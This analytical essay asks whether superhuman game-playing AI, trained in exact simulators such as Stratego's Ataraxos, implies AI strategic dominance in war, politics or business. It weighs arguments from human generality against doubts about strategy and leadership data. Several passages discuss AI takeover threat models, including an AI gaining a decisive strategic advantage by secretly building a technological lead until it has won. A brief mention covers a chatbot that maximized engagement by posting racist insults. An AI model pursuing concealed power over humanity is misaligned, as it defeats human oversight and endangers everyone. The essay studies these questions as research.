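# Human strategic success without simulators, and what it implies for AI strategy

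## What game-playing AI gets from a simulator, and the objection built on it

Computer programs now match or beat the best human players at chess, Go, poker, StarCraft II and, since 2025, the board wargame Stratego. These games all involve strategy, which in the wider sense is a plan that links means to ends against opponents who react. Strategy matters most where it adds something beyond superior resources. An army ten times the size of its enemy can win with a poor plan, but two Stratego players start with the same forty pieces, so the result mostly depends on how they use them.

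War, politics and business also call for strategy, so some people read the game results as an early sign that a machine could out-plan humans in general, and perhaps gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all the others combined. Sceptics answer that the programs trained in exact simulators, which real conflict never offers. An exact simulator reproduces the rules of a task perfectly, so a system can try any action, see the result and start again with little effort. One reply is that humans came to dominate other species without such a simulator. A counter-reply is that human strategy is mediocre and slow to improve, so human success shows little about what strategic skill can do. Much of this dispute depends on what a simulator contributes, and Stratego is a useful example.

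### From rules to skill

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange their pieces on a ten-by-ten board, and the first to capture the other's Flag wins. A piece reveals its rank only when it fights. More than 10^33 arrangements are possible, far too many for the methods that had worked in Texas hold'em poker, where a player can hold only 1,326 different hands. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to beat top human players at Stratego. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

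Ataraxos learned by self-play, without studying any human games. It played very many games against copies of itself and improved through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a number, called the reward, that measures how well the learner did.

In a typical round of training, a neural network arranges the pieces and picks the moves for both sides, at first more or less at random. When a Flag is captured, the simulator applies the rules and records the winner, and that result is the reward. (AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, received plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018).) The training procedure then adjusts the network so that choices that led to wins become more likely. The simulator resets the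 board, and the next game begins.

The result of a long game reveals little about which moves were good, so the network also learns to predict the winner from any position. If the predicted chance of winning jumps after a move, the move was probably good. Ataraxos trained only on moves with a large estimated effect, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. Self-play also remains useful for training because the opponent improves at the same pace. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that in self-play, the opponent immediately uses any small discovery against the player that made it.

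The training run included 163 million finished games and 208 billion steps. It took a week on sixteen graphics processors, and the whole system cost less than $8,000 to train. If a game takes half an hour, a person playing without sleep would need about 9,300 years to play that many games. Even so, 163 million games is a small number by the standards of the field. DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, used about 5.5 billion and still fell short of the top players.

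Sokota and colleagues designed their simulator to run about ten million board updates a second. Besides speed, it provided the truth about hidden information and the ability to reset to the middle of a game. In self-play the simulator has a record of every hidden piece, so the team could train a second network to guess the opponent's pieces by checking its guesses against that record. A general, by contrast, may never find out what the enemy had hidden. Ataraxos uses resetting to search before each move. It guesses the hidden pieces many times, plays its candidate moves forward from those imagined positions, and compares the results. This search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218 on the Elo scale used in chess. When the team replaced the learned guesses with ones that assumed a randomly playing opponent, the rating was 2,148.

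Ataraxos then played twenty games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the game's most decorated player. The program won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that it would not adapt to him, which makes the margin more impressive. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

Zewe lists military manoeuvres, business negotiations and cybersecurity among the hoped-for uses. Sokota and colleagues say their methods suit problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Cybersecurity may partly qualify, since a copy of a computer network is itself a computer network, but it is hard to see what would count as a copy of a negotiation, let alone a war.

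### The simulator objection

Researchers were already worried about that condition in 2018, when AlphaZero was new. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that he was not sure AlphaZero's ideas would carry over readily to different tasks. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," he said. Chelsea Finn, who was then training robot arms at Berkeley, pointed out that all the celebrated results came from settings that researchers could simulate perfectly. An arm could learn basic physics from her simulations, but they missed the details of touching a surface, so it still had to practise screwing on a bottle cap in the real world.

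Domingos's second complaint was that a game comes with a score to maximize, while elsewhere someone has to define the goal and can get it wrong. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose objective was to engage people on Twitter. Tay posted racist insults, which drew a lot of engagement, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

Put together, these remarks make an argument of three premises and a conclusion:

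1. The programs that beat the best humans at strategy games owe their skill to very many trials in an exact simulator, with fixed rules and a clear reward.
2. War, politics and business have no exact simulator. Their rules shift, people dispute who won, and nobody can take a move back.
3. Without an exact simulator, the same kind of training does not produce comparable skill.
4. Therefore superhuman play at games says little about whether AI will be superhuman at real strategy.

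The premise about how the programs got their skill has held up well, but some claims made alongside it in 2018 have not. At the time, hidden information looked like a separate barrier, and no program could beat the best StarCraft II players. Ataraxos has since overcome that barrier in Stratego, and Zhang and Sandholm (2026) built the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players can't see the whole board. The sceptical argument from hidden information therefore no longer holds. But both programs play games with exact rules, so neither result bears on whether a simulator is needed.

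Wargames might stand in for the simulator that real-world strategy lacks. Armed forces have long used them, and language models can now play the roles and act as umpire. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects that in an open-ended wargame the model's text determines both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. In Stratego, the rules dictate that the higher rank takes the lower, but the open-ended wargame has no rule outside the model to correct it. Self-play there would produce a system skilled at whatever the umpire finds plausible, and it is unclear how much of that skill would carry over to a real enemy.

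David Silver, first author of the AlphaGo papers, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, support the premise about training even though they have good reason to resist it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they concede that simulator-trained agents "did not leap the gap" to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards are many and ill-defined.

### When the reward comes late

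So far the objection is an observation about what has and has not worked. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, offers a reason for it. The essay argues that an AI system with long-term goals would have no overwhelming edge over humans helped by short-term AI tools. Its fourth claim is about training a learner that receives a reward only after a sequence of actions. If every step carries some chance of a dead end, the chance of ever seeing a useful reward may shrink exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps before the reward. Barak and Edelman say that their claims in general are not mathematically proven.

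If each step avoids a dead end with probability p, an attempt of H steps reaches the reward with probability p^H. With p = 0.9, a 10-step attempt reaches it about 35% of the time, so three attempts will usually be enough to see it once. A 100-step attempt reaches it about 0.003% of the time, or once in some 38,000 attempts.

Most of the 38,000 attempts fail early, after about ten steps on average, so a simulator running ten million steps a second can get through all of them in about a twenty-fifth of a second. A government that could try one grand strategy a year would need 38,000 years. Resets help even more. If a learner can recognise a dead end and go back one step, it has to clear each step only once, which takes about 111 tries for 100 steps. Barak and Edelman give this as one reason for AlphaZero's success, because in a game one can try an action, see what follows and go back to the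 same position, which "is not possible when interacting in the real world".

Theory and experiment both support the claim that going back to earlier situations helps a learner. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) proves that a learner able to return to situations it has already seen can solve a class of problems for which no efficient method was known without that ability. The paper also cites Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for its rare rewards, where a program with resets beat the best programs without them by a wide margin.

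But the formula must be incomplete, because it implies that Ataraxos would be impossible. Its training games averaged nearly 1,300 steps. At p = 0.9, even a horizon of 1,000 gives a survival chance of about 2 in 10^46, and no simulator is fast enough to overcome those odds. Self-play avoids this problem because in a game between equals, one side wins when the other loses, and the network learns from both. A long horizon is therefore a problem only to the extent that it makes it common for the system to learn nothing from an attempt.

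Researchers study this difficulty with a toy problem called the combination lock. At each step, one action leads to the next step and the others end the attempt, and the only reward comes at the last step. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a textbook, shows that a learner exploring this problem at random must in effect guess the entire code at once. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a test lock with 100 steps and ten actions at each, where random search succeeds with probability 10^-100.

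A less naive learner does much better on the simple lock. It remembers where it has been, and whenever it returns to a familiar state, it tries an action it has not tried there before. It finds the code digit by digit, and *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the number of attempts grows only as a power of H. So Claim 4 applies to learners that explore badly, not to all learners. However, this method assumes that every attempt begins from the same place, and a country that has lost a war cannot return to its prewar position and try again.

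A simulator helps a lot with some problems but is useless for others. In the harder versions of the lock, the learner sees only a scrambled observation of the state, so it cannot easily tell whether it has been there before. The same paper proves that efficient learning is then impossible under certain assumptions, even with generous access to a simulator. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) constructs another lock on which the learner fails even with resets, because the observations reveal essentially nothing about the code.

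### A limit on methods or a limit on intelligence

People who raise the simulator objection can mean either of two claims, and they often switch between them. The modest claim is that present training methods are limited, because reinforcement learning from scratch needs a huge number of repeatable trials that are easy to run and have a clear reward, and real conflicts do not provide them. The more ambitious claim is that no learner, human or machine, could become much better at strategy than people already are without an exact simulator.

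The evidence above favours the limit on methods. Claim 4 begins "When training with reinforcement learning", and Silver and Sutton treat the gap between simulation and reality as an engineering problem. They propose agents that learn from a long stream of real experience, take their rewards from measurable things such as profit, sales or exam results, and build a world model that predicts the effects of their actions. Such signals arrive well before the final outcome, which would make the exponential less steep, but they may not reward the right behaviour. Tay, for example, had excellent engagement figures even though it failed.

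The limit on intelligence follows only if nothing else can replace the simulator, and the proofs about locks do not show that. A lock's code is arbitrary by design, so neither experience with other locks nor reading helps to find it. But human opponents have habits, interests and supply problems that resemble those of earlier opponents, and a learner might learn a good deal about them without fighting a war. Barak and Edelman separately argue that the world's unpredictability over long horizons would limit even a perfectly trained planner, but that argument does not depend on simulators.

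The two readings also differ in what would refute them. A better training method could overturn the limit on methods. A single creature that became very good at strategy without having an exact simulator would refute the limit on intelligence, and humans are the obvious candidate.

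## The argument that humans won without simulators

In his 2020 report *AGI Safety from First Principles*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, set out a careful version of the argument from human success. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. Ngo agrees with the sceptics that nobody can simulate some of the most important jobs, but he thinks AI will learn to do them anyway, much as people do.

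### A job that nobody can simulate

Ngo describes two approaches to making an AI system good at a task. In the task-based approach, developers train the system for each task separately. He compares this to electricity, which has many uses but requires engineers to design a separate device for each one. The programs that play Go and StarCraft came from this approach. In the generalisation-based approach, the system can do a new task with little or no training on it, because it reuses what it learned from other tasks. Ngo's example is GPT-2, an early language model trained only to predict the next word of a text, which got the best results of its time on many other language tasks.

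The two approaches differ by degree. AlphaZero trained against itself and then played humans, who have different styles, so even AlphaZero generalised a little. Ngo expects the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever there is plenty of data, and he thinks it might automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. He thinks it probably won't automate some jobs, such as running a company.

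A chief executive sets the company's direction, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Each of these depends on the industry, the company's size and culture, its competitors, the government, and how all of them will change over the next few decades. Ngo considers it virtually impossible to simulate enough of the world to produce training data for this. There are also far too few real chief executives to learn from. One who made twenty decisions every working day for thirty years would make about 150,000. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, trained on 208 billion steps, roughly the number of decisions in 1.4 million such careers.

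Ngo would instead train a system on other tasks with plenty of data, even if they are very different from running a company. For example, it might learn to follow instructions in a simulated world and pick up planning and learning skills that let it adapt quickly to a real job. His proposal still uses simulators, but they no longer need to be exact.

Ngo expects this to work because it worked for humans. Evolution and childhood prepared people for tasks very different from the ones they do as adults, yet some become good chief executives with what he considers little further training. He attributes this mostly to abstraction, the skill of finding the structure that different situations have in common. Communication and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think and want) then let people share their ideas. In strategy, theory of mind also helps to predict what an opponent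 will do.

In the 2022 interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo told Filan that a general intelligence copes with a wide range of environments, learns new tasks from a few examples, and acts coherently over weeks or months. He thinks these abilities go together. A system can rely on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain with a lot of data, but in the other cases it has to learn more from less data. War and politics require all three abilities at once.

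### Walking on the Moon

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, makes a similar argument. In *Full Transcript*, a 2023 interview with the podcast Bankless, he says that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at a beehive and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. Humans have also walked on the Moon, although natural selection never favoured anyone for being good at it. Yudkowsky explains that some parts of human intelligence work in any universe with "simplicities, regularities, things that recur over and over again". Steel that is hard on Earth will probably be hard on the Moon, so engineers could plan the trip before anyone had been there.

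Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares repeated the argument in 2025, in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea, but humans have gone faster and deeper in vehicles they designed. Yudkowsky and Soares judge an intelligence more by how much it can learn than by how much it already knows. They imagine two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises her routes to the office and the shops, while Beth studies a map. Alice may drive her usual routes faster, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been.

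They also admit that nobody has a mature theory of how generality works, or a way to measure it. This is a gap in the argument, because without a measure it is hard to say how far a skill learned in one field should carry over to another.

A general planner would have an important advantage in strategy because it could consider actions outside a fixed set of rules, and real strategy involves many such actions. The reference article *General intelligence* gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo could only plan in legal Go moves. It could not plan to phone Lee in the middle of the night so that he would play badly the next day, because it did not model phones or humans. A more general system with the same goal might work out that people need sleep and that a ringing phone wakes them.

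The Moon landing is a weaker example than it looks, however, because the Moon doesn't react to what NASA does. An enemy who sees a plan working will try to counter it, so the regularities a strategist relies on can disappear because he relied on them. The landing is excellent evidence that humans can solve engineering problems they did not evolve for, but it is much less clear what it shows about beating opponents who react.

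### From "not necessary" to "will dominate"

Ngo and Yudkowsky do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument against the simulator objection, but it can take this form:

1. Humans became strategically superior to other species, and some groups of humans to others.
2. None of them had an exact simulator.
3. Therefore exact simulators are not necessary for strategic superiority.
4. Humans managed without one because they could generalise.
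5. AI systems can learn to generalise at least as well as humans.
6. Therefore AI can reach strategic superiority by generalising.
7. Much greater strategic skill than the human level is possible, and some AI system will reach it well ahead of its rivals.
8. Skill on that scale brings power over everyone else.
9. Therefore AI will reach strategic superiority by a margin that gives it dominance.

The three conclusions are of rising strength, and it is easy to accept the weakest and come away believing the strongest.

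Step 3, that exact simulators are not necessary, needs only the two premises before it, because a single counterexample is enough to establish it. Almost nobody would dispute that humans lacked an exact simulator, although one could say that evolution amounted to a very long series of trials for them. The premise that humans succeeded through strategy is easier to dispute. If they won through numbers, tools or disease, then their success was not really strategic, and it is little evidence of how anyone gets good at strategy.

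Superiority is also relative to a competitor. Humans are superior to wolves and chimpanzees, which do not make long-term plans against them. This shows that a creature can outdo chimpanzees without a simulator, but sceptics doubt that a machine can outdo humans without one. The counterexample is still useful because, if humans surpassed chimpanzees without a simulator, anyone who thinks a machine will need one to surpass humans should explain why.

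AI superiority through generalising (step 6) also requires that generalising is what made humans good at strategy and that machines can learn to do it too. The first condition is less certain than the Moon example suggests. *General intelligence* lists "outwitting other humans" among the specialised abilities that humans evolved, along with walking, running and throwing stones, so strategy against other people may be partly an instinct. If it is, an AI could be general enough to design a rocket and still be a poor negotiator. The article allows for a general mind that is weaker than a human one because it lacks this kind of special support.

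Ngo considers some researchers' view that humans only became so intelligent because of a social arms race, in which each generation had to outwit cleverer rivals. He replies that developers could recreate most such conditions in artificial training environments. This is plausible, but the system would then learn to deal with opponents in a simulated society and have to apply what it learned to a real one. Bottle caps are easier to model than people, yet Chelsea Finn's robot arms still had to practise on real ones.

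A different doubt comes from *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, which points out that programs won at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence. It argues that each such success should make people less confident that the best way to master one domain is to build a general mind and let it specialise. Ngo could accept these examples, since chess and quiz questions are tasks with plenty of data. His claim is about jobs like the chief executive's, where a specialised program has little data to learn from.

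### Whether breadth comes from the brain or the data

Quintin Pope, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals their developers intend), has written the most detailed criticism of Yudkowsky's account of human generality. The dispute is about what a machine would need to generalise as humans do.

Yudkowsky thinks humans are only partly general. He says in the Bankless interview that if they were fully general, they would be as good at programming as they are at throwing things. He imagines a more general mind that would reprogram itself whenever it met something unfamiliar. Pope replied in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that evolution gave humans a learning process biased towards the skills that helped their ancestors survive, rather than a fixed set of skills. He compares this to the transformer, the kind of neural network behind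 today's language models. Its inventors designed it for language, but with almost no changes it can also learn to recognise images, process audio and play games. Pope also thinks humans can already reprogram themselves to a large extent by changing what they learn from. Someone who meets an unfamiliar problem can read a book about it, ask other people or run an experiment.

A second essay, Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), explains the sudden rise of humans in the same way. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but human culture passes on some of what people learn. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes only one per generation. Even if culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast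 as evolution. On this view, humans became capable in so many fields because they kept improving their "training data", mostly through science. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect a sudden jump in an AI system's generality unless its training data also expands.

If he is right, the Moon landing was less of a leap, because the engineers had studied physics and could draw on centuries of other people's experiments. They didn't have to generalize directly from life on the savannah to landing on the Moon. Success still wouldn't require an exact simulator, since books and experiments aren't simulators, but it would require good data. Physics has much better data than war does. Physicists can repeat an experiment many times, while historians still argue about why particular wars began.

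Pope himself makes a similar distinction between Go, where DeepMind didn't need human examples, and open-ended work such as research, where nobody can automatically generate a million scientific advances with a score for each. This is even more true of grand strategy.

The word "general" is also ambiguous in the transformer comparison. The comparison shows that one learning method works in many fields if engineers train a new network on data from each. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison when they point out that the methods behind AlphaGo also worked for chess and Atari games. But for his chief executive, Ngo needs a single trained system that carries what it has learned into a job for which there is hardly any data. GPT-2 is therefore better evidence for his argument than AlphaGo.

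Pope also objected to Yudkowsky's claim in the interview that current AI systems, unlike humans, do not get smarter as they run, arguing that they get smarter throughout their training. Yudkowsky replied that he meant that GPT-4, then the newest model, did not become smarter each time someone used it. Pope did not think this made the claim right. He said that developers could keep training a model on its conversations, and that a model can already use what it reads within a conversation, so the gap with humans is one of degree. The gap is still important for strategy, because a commander who learns nothing between battles will keep making the same mistake, and the enemy will notice.

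Other critics accept most of Pope's history but draw the opposite lesson. If humans rose so quickly because each generation could improve what the next one learned from, then AI systems that help to design their successors, or that look for new training data, might also advance quickly. Pope names both as possible routes to very fast progress, but he expects a smaller jump than the human one because neither would release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than what came before. His critics find this distinction too fine. They also object to his claim that the human case is no evidence at all. They argue that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady improvement to develop, people would have taken that as a sign that AI would develop slowly too, so its fast rise must be some evidence that AI could develop quickly.

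*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* questions the argument's account of history. Evolution had already produced mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same. About a tenth of the neurons in two areas of the monkey brain are mirror neurons. If monkeys already have some of the machinery for learning from each other, it is less obvious that culture alone explains why only humans took off.

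Pope's criticism is strongest against the idea of a sudden leap in ability. It gives much less reason to doubt that AI could become a good strategist by generalising, because he too thinks powerful thinking comes from fairly simple learning processes applied to rich data, though he would expect a lot to depend on the data.

### From skill to dominance

The strongest conclusion (step 9) needs a wide gap between human skill and what is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers one reason to expect it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they fill that role because they got there first. Brains improved slowly, over millions of years, so the first species to cross the threshold would probably have crossed it by a small margin. Evolution has had little time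 to widen that margin, because farming and the first civilisations arose only within about the last 12,000 years.

Even if this is true, it only establishes the minimum. The maximum could be far above the human level or quite near it. The minimum is also for starting a technological civilisation, which is different from strategy. Humans might be close to the minimum for technology and still not very far from the best anyone can do in war, if most of what decides a war is impossible to foresee.

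Philosophy Now's *We’re as Smart as the Universe Gets* takes nearly the opposite view to Bostrom's. It argues that the intelligence that comes with language has a ceiling, because natural selection cannot act on any improvement beyond it. But this would only explain why evolution stopped, since an engineer can keep improving a machine for reasons unrelated to reproduction.

Ngo gives more direct reasons to think that machines could go further. Transistors pass signals about four million times as fast as neurons, a neural network could be several orders of magnitude larger than a brain, and copying a trained system costs much less than training it. In the interview with Filan, he imagines 10,000 of the best scientists thinking a thousand times faster. They would do 500 years of thinking in six months, though Ngo admits that they would find it harder to interact with the outside world. This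 drawback is serious in strategy. A general staff that thought a thousand times faster could compare many more plans before each move, but it would still have to wait for the enemy to respond to find out whether its plan was any good.

"Smarter" may also be the wrong way to describe the gap. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) criticises placing animals, humans and machines on a single scale of intelligence. If there is no such scale, a system can be far ahead of humans in some respects and behind in others, and "by a wide margin" has no clear meaning unless the task is specified. Yudkowsky defines superintelligence as something that beats "any human, and the entire human civilization" at every cognitive task. Pope finds that bar much too high, since an AI system could be dangerous or transform society while it was still worse than humans at some things. If he is right,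 dominance is easier to reach, because a system that was brilliant at research or persuasion could perhaps achieve it while being mediocre at everything else.

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. The website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sums up such a conflict with the words "The contest wouldn't even be close." According to a Lawfare review, the book leaves unsettled, among other questions, whether a hostile AI would really succeed in overthrowing humanity.

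Skill decides real conflicts less reliably than it decides chess games, because chess players start with the same pieces. Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to the chess engine Stockfish, whose moves no human can improve on. But a brilliant strategist with no army, money or friends first has to acquire some of them. In the disaster that Yudkowsky describes on the podcast, the AI gets better at building AI, gains an enormous technological lead, and keeps the conflict secret until it has won. The secrecy is good strategy, but the AI wins mostly because of its technology.

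Another weak point in the argument is that an AI may not gain the lead over its rivals that humans had. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo examines an argument by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees mainly for technology, science or the ability to build up a culture, so many easy improvements were still available when those abilities suddenly became valuable. AI developers, by contrast, have been trying to make their systems useful all along and should have made many of the easy improvements already. If Christiano is right, AI's strategic skill would rise quickly but without one huge jump, and competitors would have time to copy each advance. The best system might then be far better at strategy than any unaided human and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because its opponents would be using systems that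 were nearly as good.

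## The reply that human strategy is weak and power comes from elsewhere

The weak-strategy reply to the argument from human success is that humans succeeded while planning rather badly. People who make this reply may mean that humans plan badly, that planning has little effect on who wins, or that nobody could get much better at planning. They often switch between these claims without noticing, although each needs its own evidence and some would weaken the argument far more than others.

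### Ten doubts about strategy

The most thorough case for doubt comes from Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University who once worked on the US National Security Council. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), he defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends" and expects it to add value to the resources a side already has. He then sets out ten critiques of the idea that anyone can do this with much success. They concern risk assessment, psychology, organisations and politics.

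Risk is hard to judge because people grade a strategy by its result. Betts's example is Winston Churchill, who chose to fight on in 1940 as France collapsed. Britain ended up on the winning side, so the choice now looks like genius. But Churchill could not know that Germany would invade the Soviet Union a year later, or that the United States would enter the war by the end of 1941. If neither had happened, historians might describe the same decision as a disastrous gamble. A sceptic can conclude that nobody can tell a reasonable risk from a foolish one at the moment of choosing. Wars also have so many interacting causes that the results may have little to do with the plan.

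According to the psychological critiques, leaders may act from motives they don't recognise, and they can't keep all the variables of a war in view. A threat that seems clear to the government making it may mean something else to an enemy from a different culture.

Organisations also fail to carry out plans as intended. Supplies arrive late and units get lost, which the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction. In a review also titled *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Walling (2015) describes another of the critiques, goal displacement, in which an army's standard procedures become ends in themselves instead of serving the plan.

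Politics makes it hard to stick to any plan, especially in a democracy, and it rewards compromise. Clausewitz remarked that a short jump is easier than a long one, but nobody who wanted to cross a wide ditch would begin by jumping halfway. In a later book, Betts applied this to the American interventions of the 1990s in Somalia and the Balkans. He thought the government had sent enough troops to put Americans in danger but too few to achieve anything decisive.

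Betts answers each critique, though by his own account he rescues strategy only in part. In Walling's summary, Betts shows that no single critique proves strategy impossible, but together they make him expect that whatever can go wrong often will. Churchill, for example, couldn't foresee how the war would go, but he could compare the odds of fighting on with what a peace granted by Hitler was likely to be worth. Such a comparison can make some choices better than others without making any of them safe.

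Betts ends by advising governments to avoid war unless the stakes are very high, to concentrate their forces if they do fight, and to keep their plans simple, because a plan with fewer parts has fewer places for friction. If every part of a plan must work and each has an independent 90% chance, a plan with three parts succeeds about 73% of the time and a plan with ten parts about 35%. Walling is less sure about concentrating force, since some threats are too serious to ignore but too small to justify a major war.

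All this advice assumes that leaders can learn to choose better plans. Betts therefore gives strong support to the claim that humans plan badly, some support to the claim that planning affects outcomes less than people think, and hardly any to the claim that nobody could plan better. A machine might also escape some of his critiques, perhaps by keeping track of more variables than a general can. It would still face friction if it commanded human soldiers, and no planner can avoid irreducible error, the part of an outcome that nobody could have predicted.

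### What Swedish conscripts' scores show about leaders

Barak and Edelman argue that this unpredictable part grows as planners look further ahead, so extra intelligence should help less with long-term decisions than with short-term ones. They look for signs of this in who becomes a leader. Their data come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked the careers of Swedish men to the tests they had taken for military service, usually at 18. The cognitive test, which is close to an IQ test, is scored from 1 to 9, and the middle fifth of the men tested get a 5.

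| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

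The heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the average. The heads of large firms are only about 0.85 standard deviations above it. Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies are hiring the wrong people and would do better with cleverer ones, because companies that pay so much have a strong incentive to look for the best.

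These figures count against the idea that intelligence alone makes a leader, but they are weaker evidence that extra intelligence is of little use in long-term planning. The difference between doctors and the heads of large firms is about a third of a standard deviation, or five IQ points, and entry to medical school depends heavily on grades. Within each kind of leadership, average scores rise with the level of the position. The scores of heads of firms rise from 5.8 to 6.7 as firms get bigger, and Dal Bó and colleagues find a similar rise from candidates who lost, to elected councillors, to mayors, to members of parliament. Barak and Edelman count a decision as longer-term if it involves more people as well as more time, so on their account the head of a large firm should gain less from intelligence than the head of a small one.

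Sorting jobs by time horizon is also open to question. A reader of the essay pointed out that scientists may follow programmes for decades. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman made it work. Meanwhile, many companies plan for the next quarter and many politicians for the next election.

Leaders also need qualities that the cognitive test doesn't measure. Psychologists interviewed the conscripts who scored at least 5 on that test and gave them a separate leadership score for traits such as emotional stability and social maturity. The economists and political scientists in the Swedish data have high cognitive scores but some of the lowest leadership scores, while mayors, members of parliament and company heads score higher on leadership.

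*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) studied this selection more closely, using the same military tests and the records of about 26,000 chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of more than 10 billion kronor) was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, the top 8% for the traits judged in the interview, and the top 5% for a combination of those two and height. In the paper's estimate of how much each trait counted towards becoming a chief executive, the interview traits had a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%.

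By this reckoning, a centimetre of height counted about as much as one IQ point. Height presumably doesn't make people better planners, so the weights reflect what companies choose, which may differ from what makes a strategy good. For every head of a large company, more than a hundred men with a better combination of traits than the median head were working in lower management. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits are probably necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient.

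Barak and Edelman's argument depends on the benefit of intelligence levelling off, and the evidence for this is mixed. Among company heads, pay and firm size rise almost in a straight line with the traits and show no sign of levelling off. But the relation is weak, and the traits explain even less of the differences in how executives run their firms. Barak and Edelman add that leaders often succeed in one place and fail in another that seems similar, as Steve Jobs did at Apple and NeXT. This could mean that luck matters a great deal, or that the skill exists but depends on knowing a particular business.

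The range of human scores is also narrow. The top score of 9 covers the best 4% of men, so the test can't separate someone who just reaches that group from someone in the top 0.1%. About 17% of the heads of large companies are in the top group, over four times the share in the population. And because the scale only compares people with each other, a weak link between score and success would be a poor guide to the effect of ability far beyond the human range.

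### Power through authority and trust

Leaders with ordinary scores are less puzzling if their power comes from other people's cooperation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and someone objected that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts the objection. He writes that all three are clearly competent, but that his definition had turned intelligence into power, and by that standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He points out that physicists don't run the world, so if intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it.

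Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. He argues that real-world power depends more on having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate.

Patel does think intelligence matters for groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him could build a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that test scores predict a person's income only modestly but track the success of whole nations closely. The national comparison is weak evidence that higher scores cause success, since richer countries also have better schools and health care. Patel concludes that automated firms will probably outcompete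 everyone else in the usual capitalist ways, and that this is more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone.

Stalin is an awkward example of authority as an alternative to strategy, because he used strategy to win his authority. As general secretary of the Communist Party, he placed supporters in important posts while his better-known rivals argued with one another, and then he defeated those rivals one by one. This plan linked means to ends against opponents who could react. Patel has a good case that a physicist and a ruler need different abilities, but a ruler's authority can still come from strategy.

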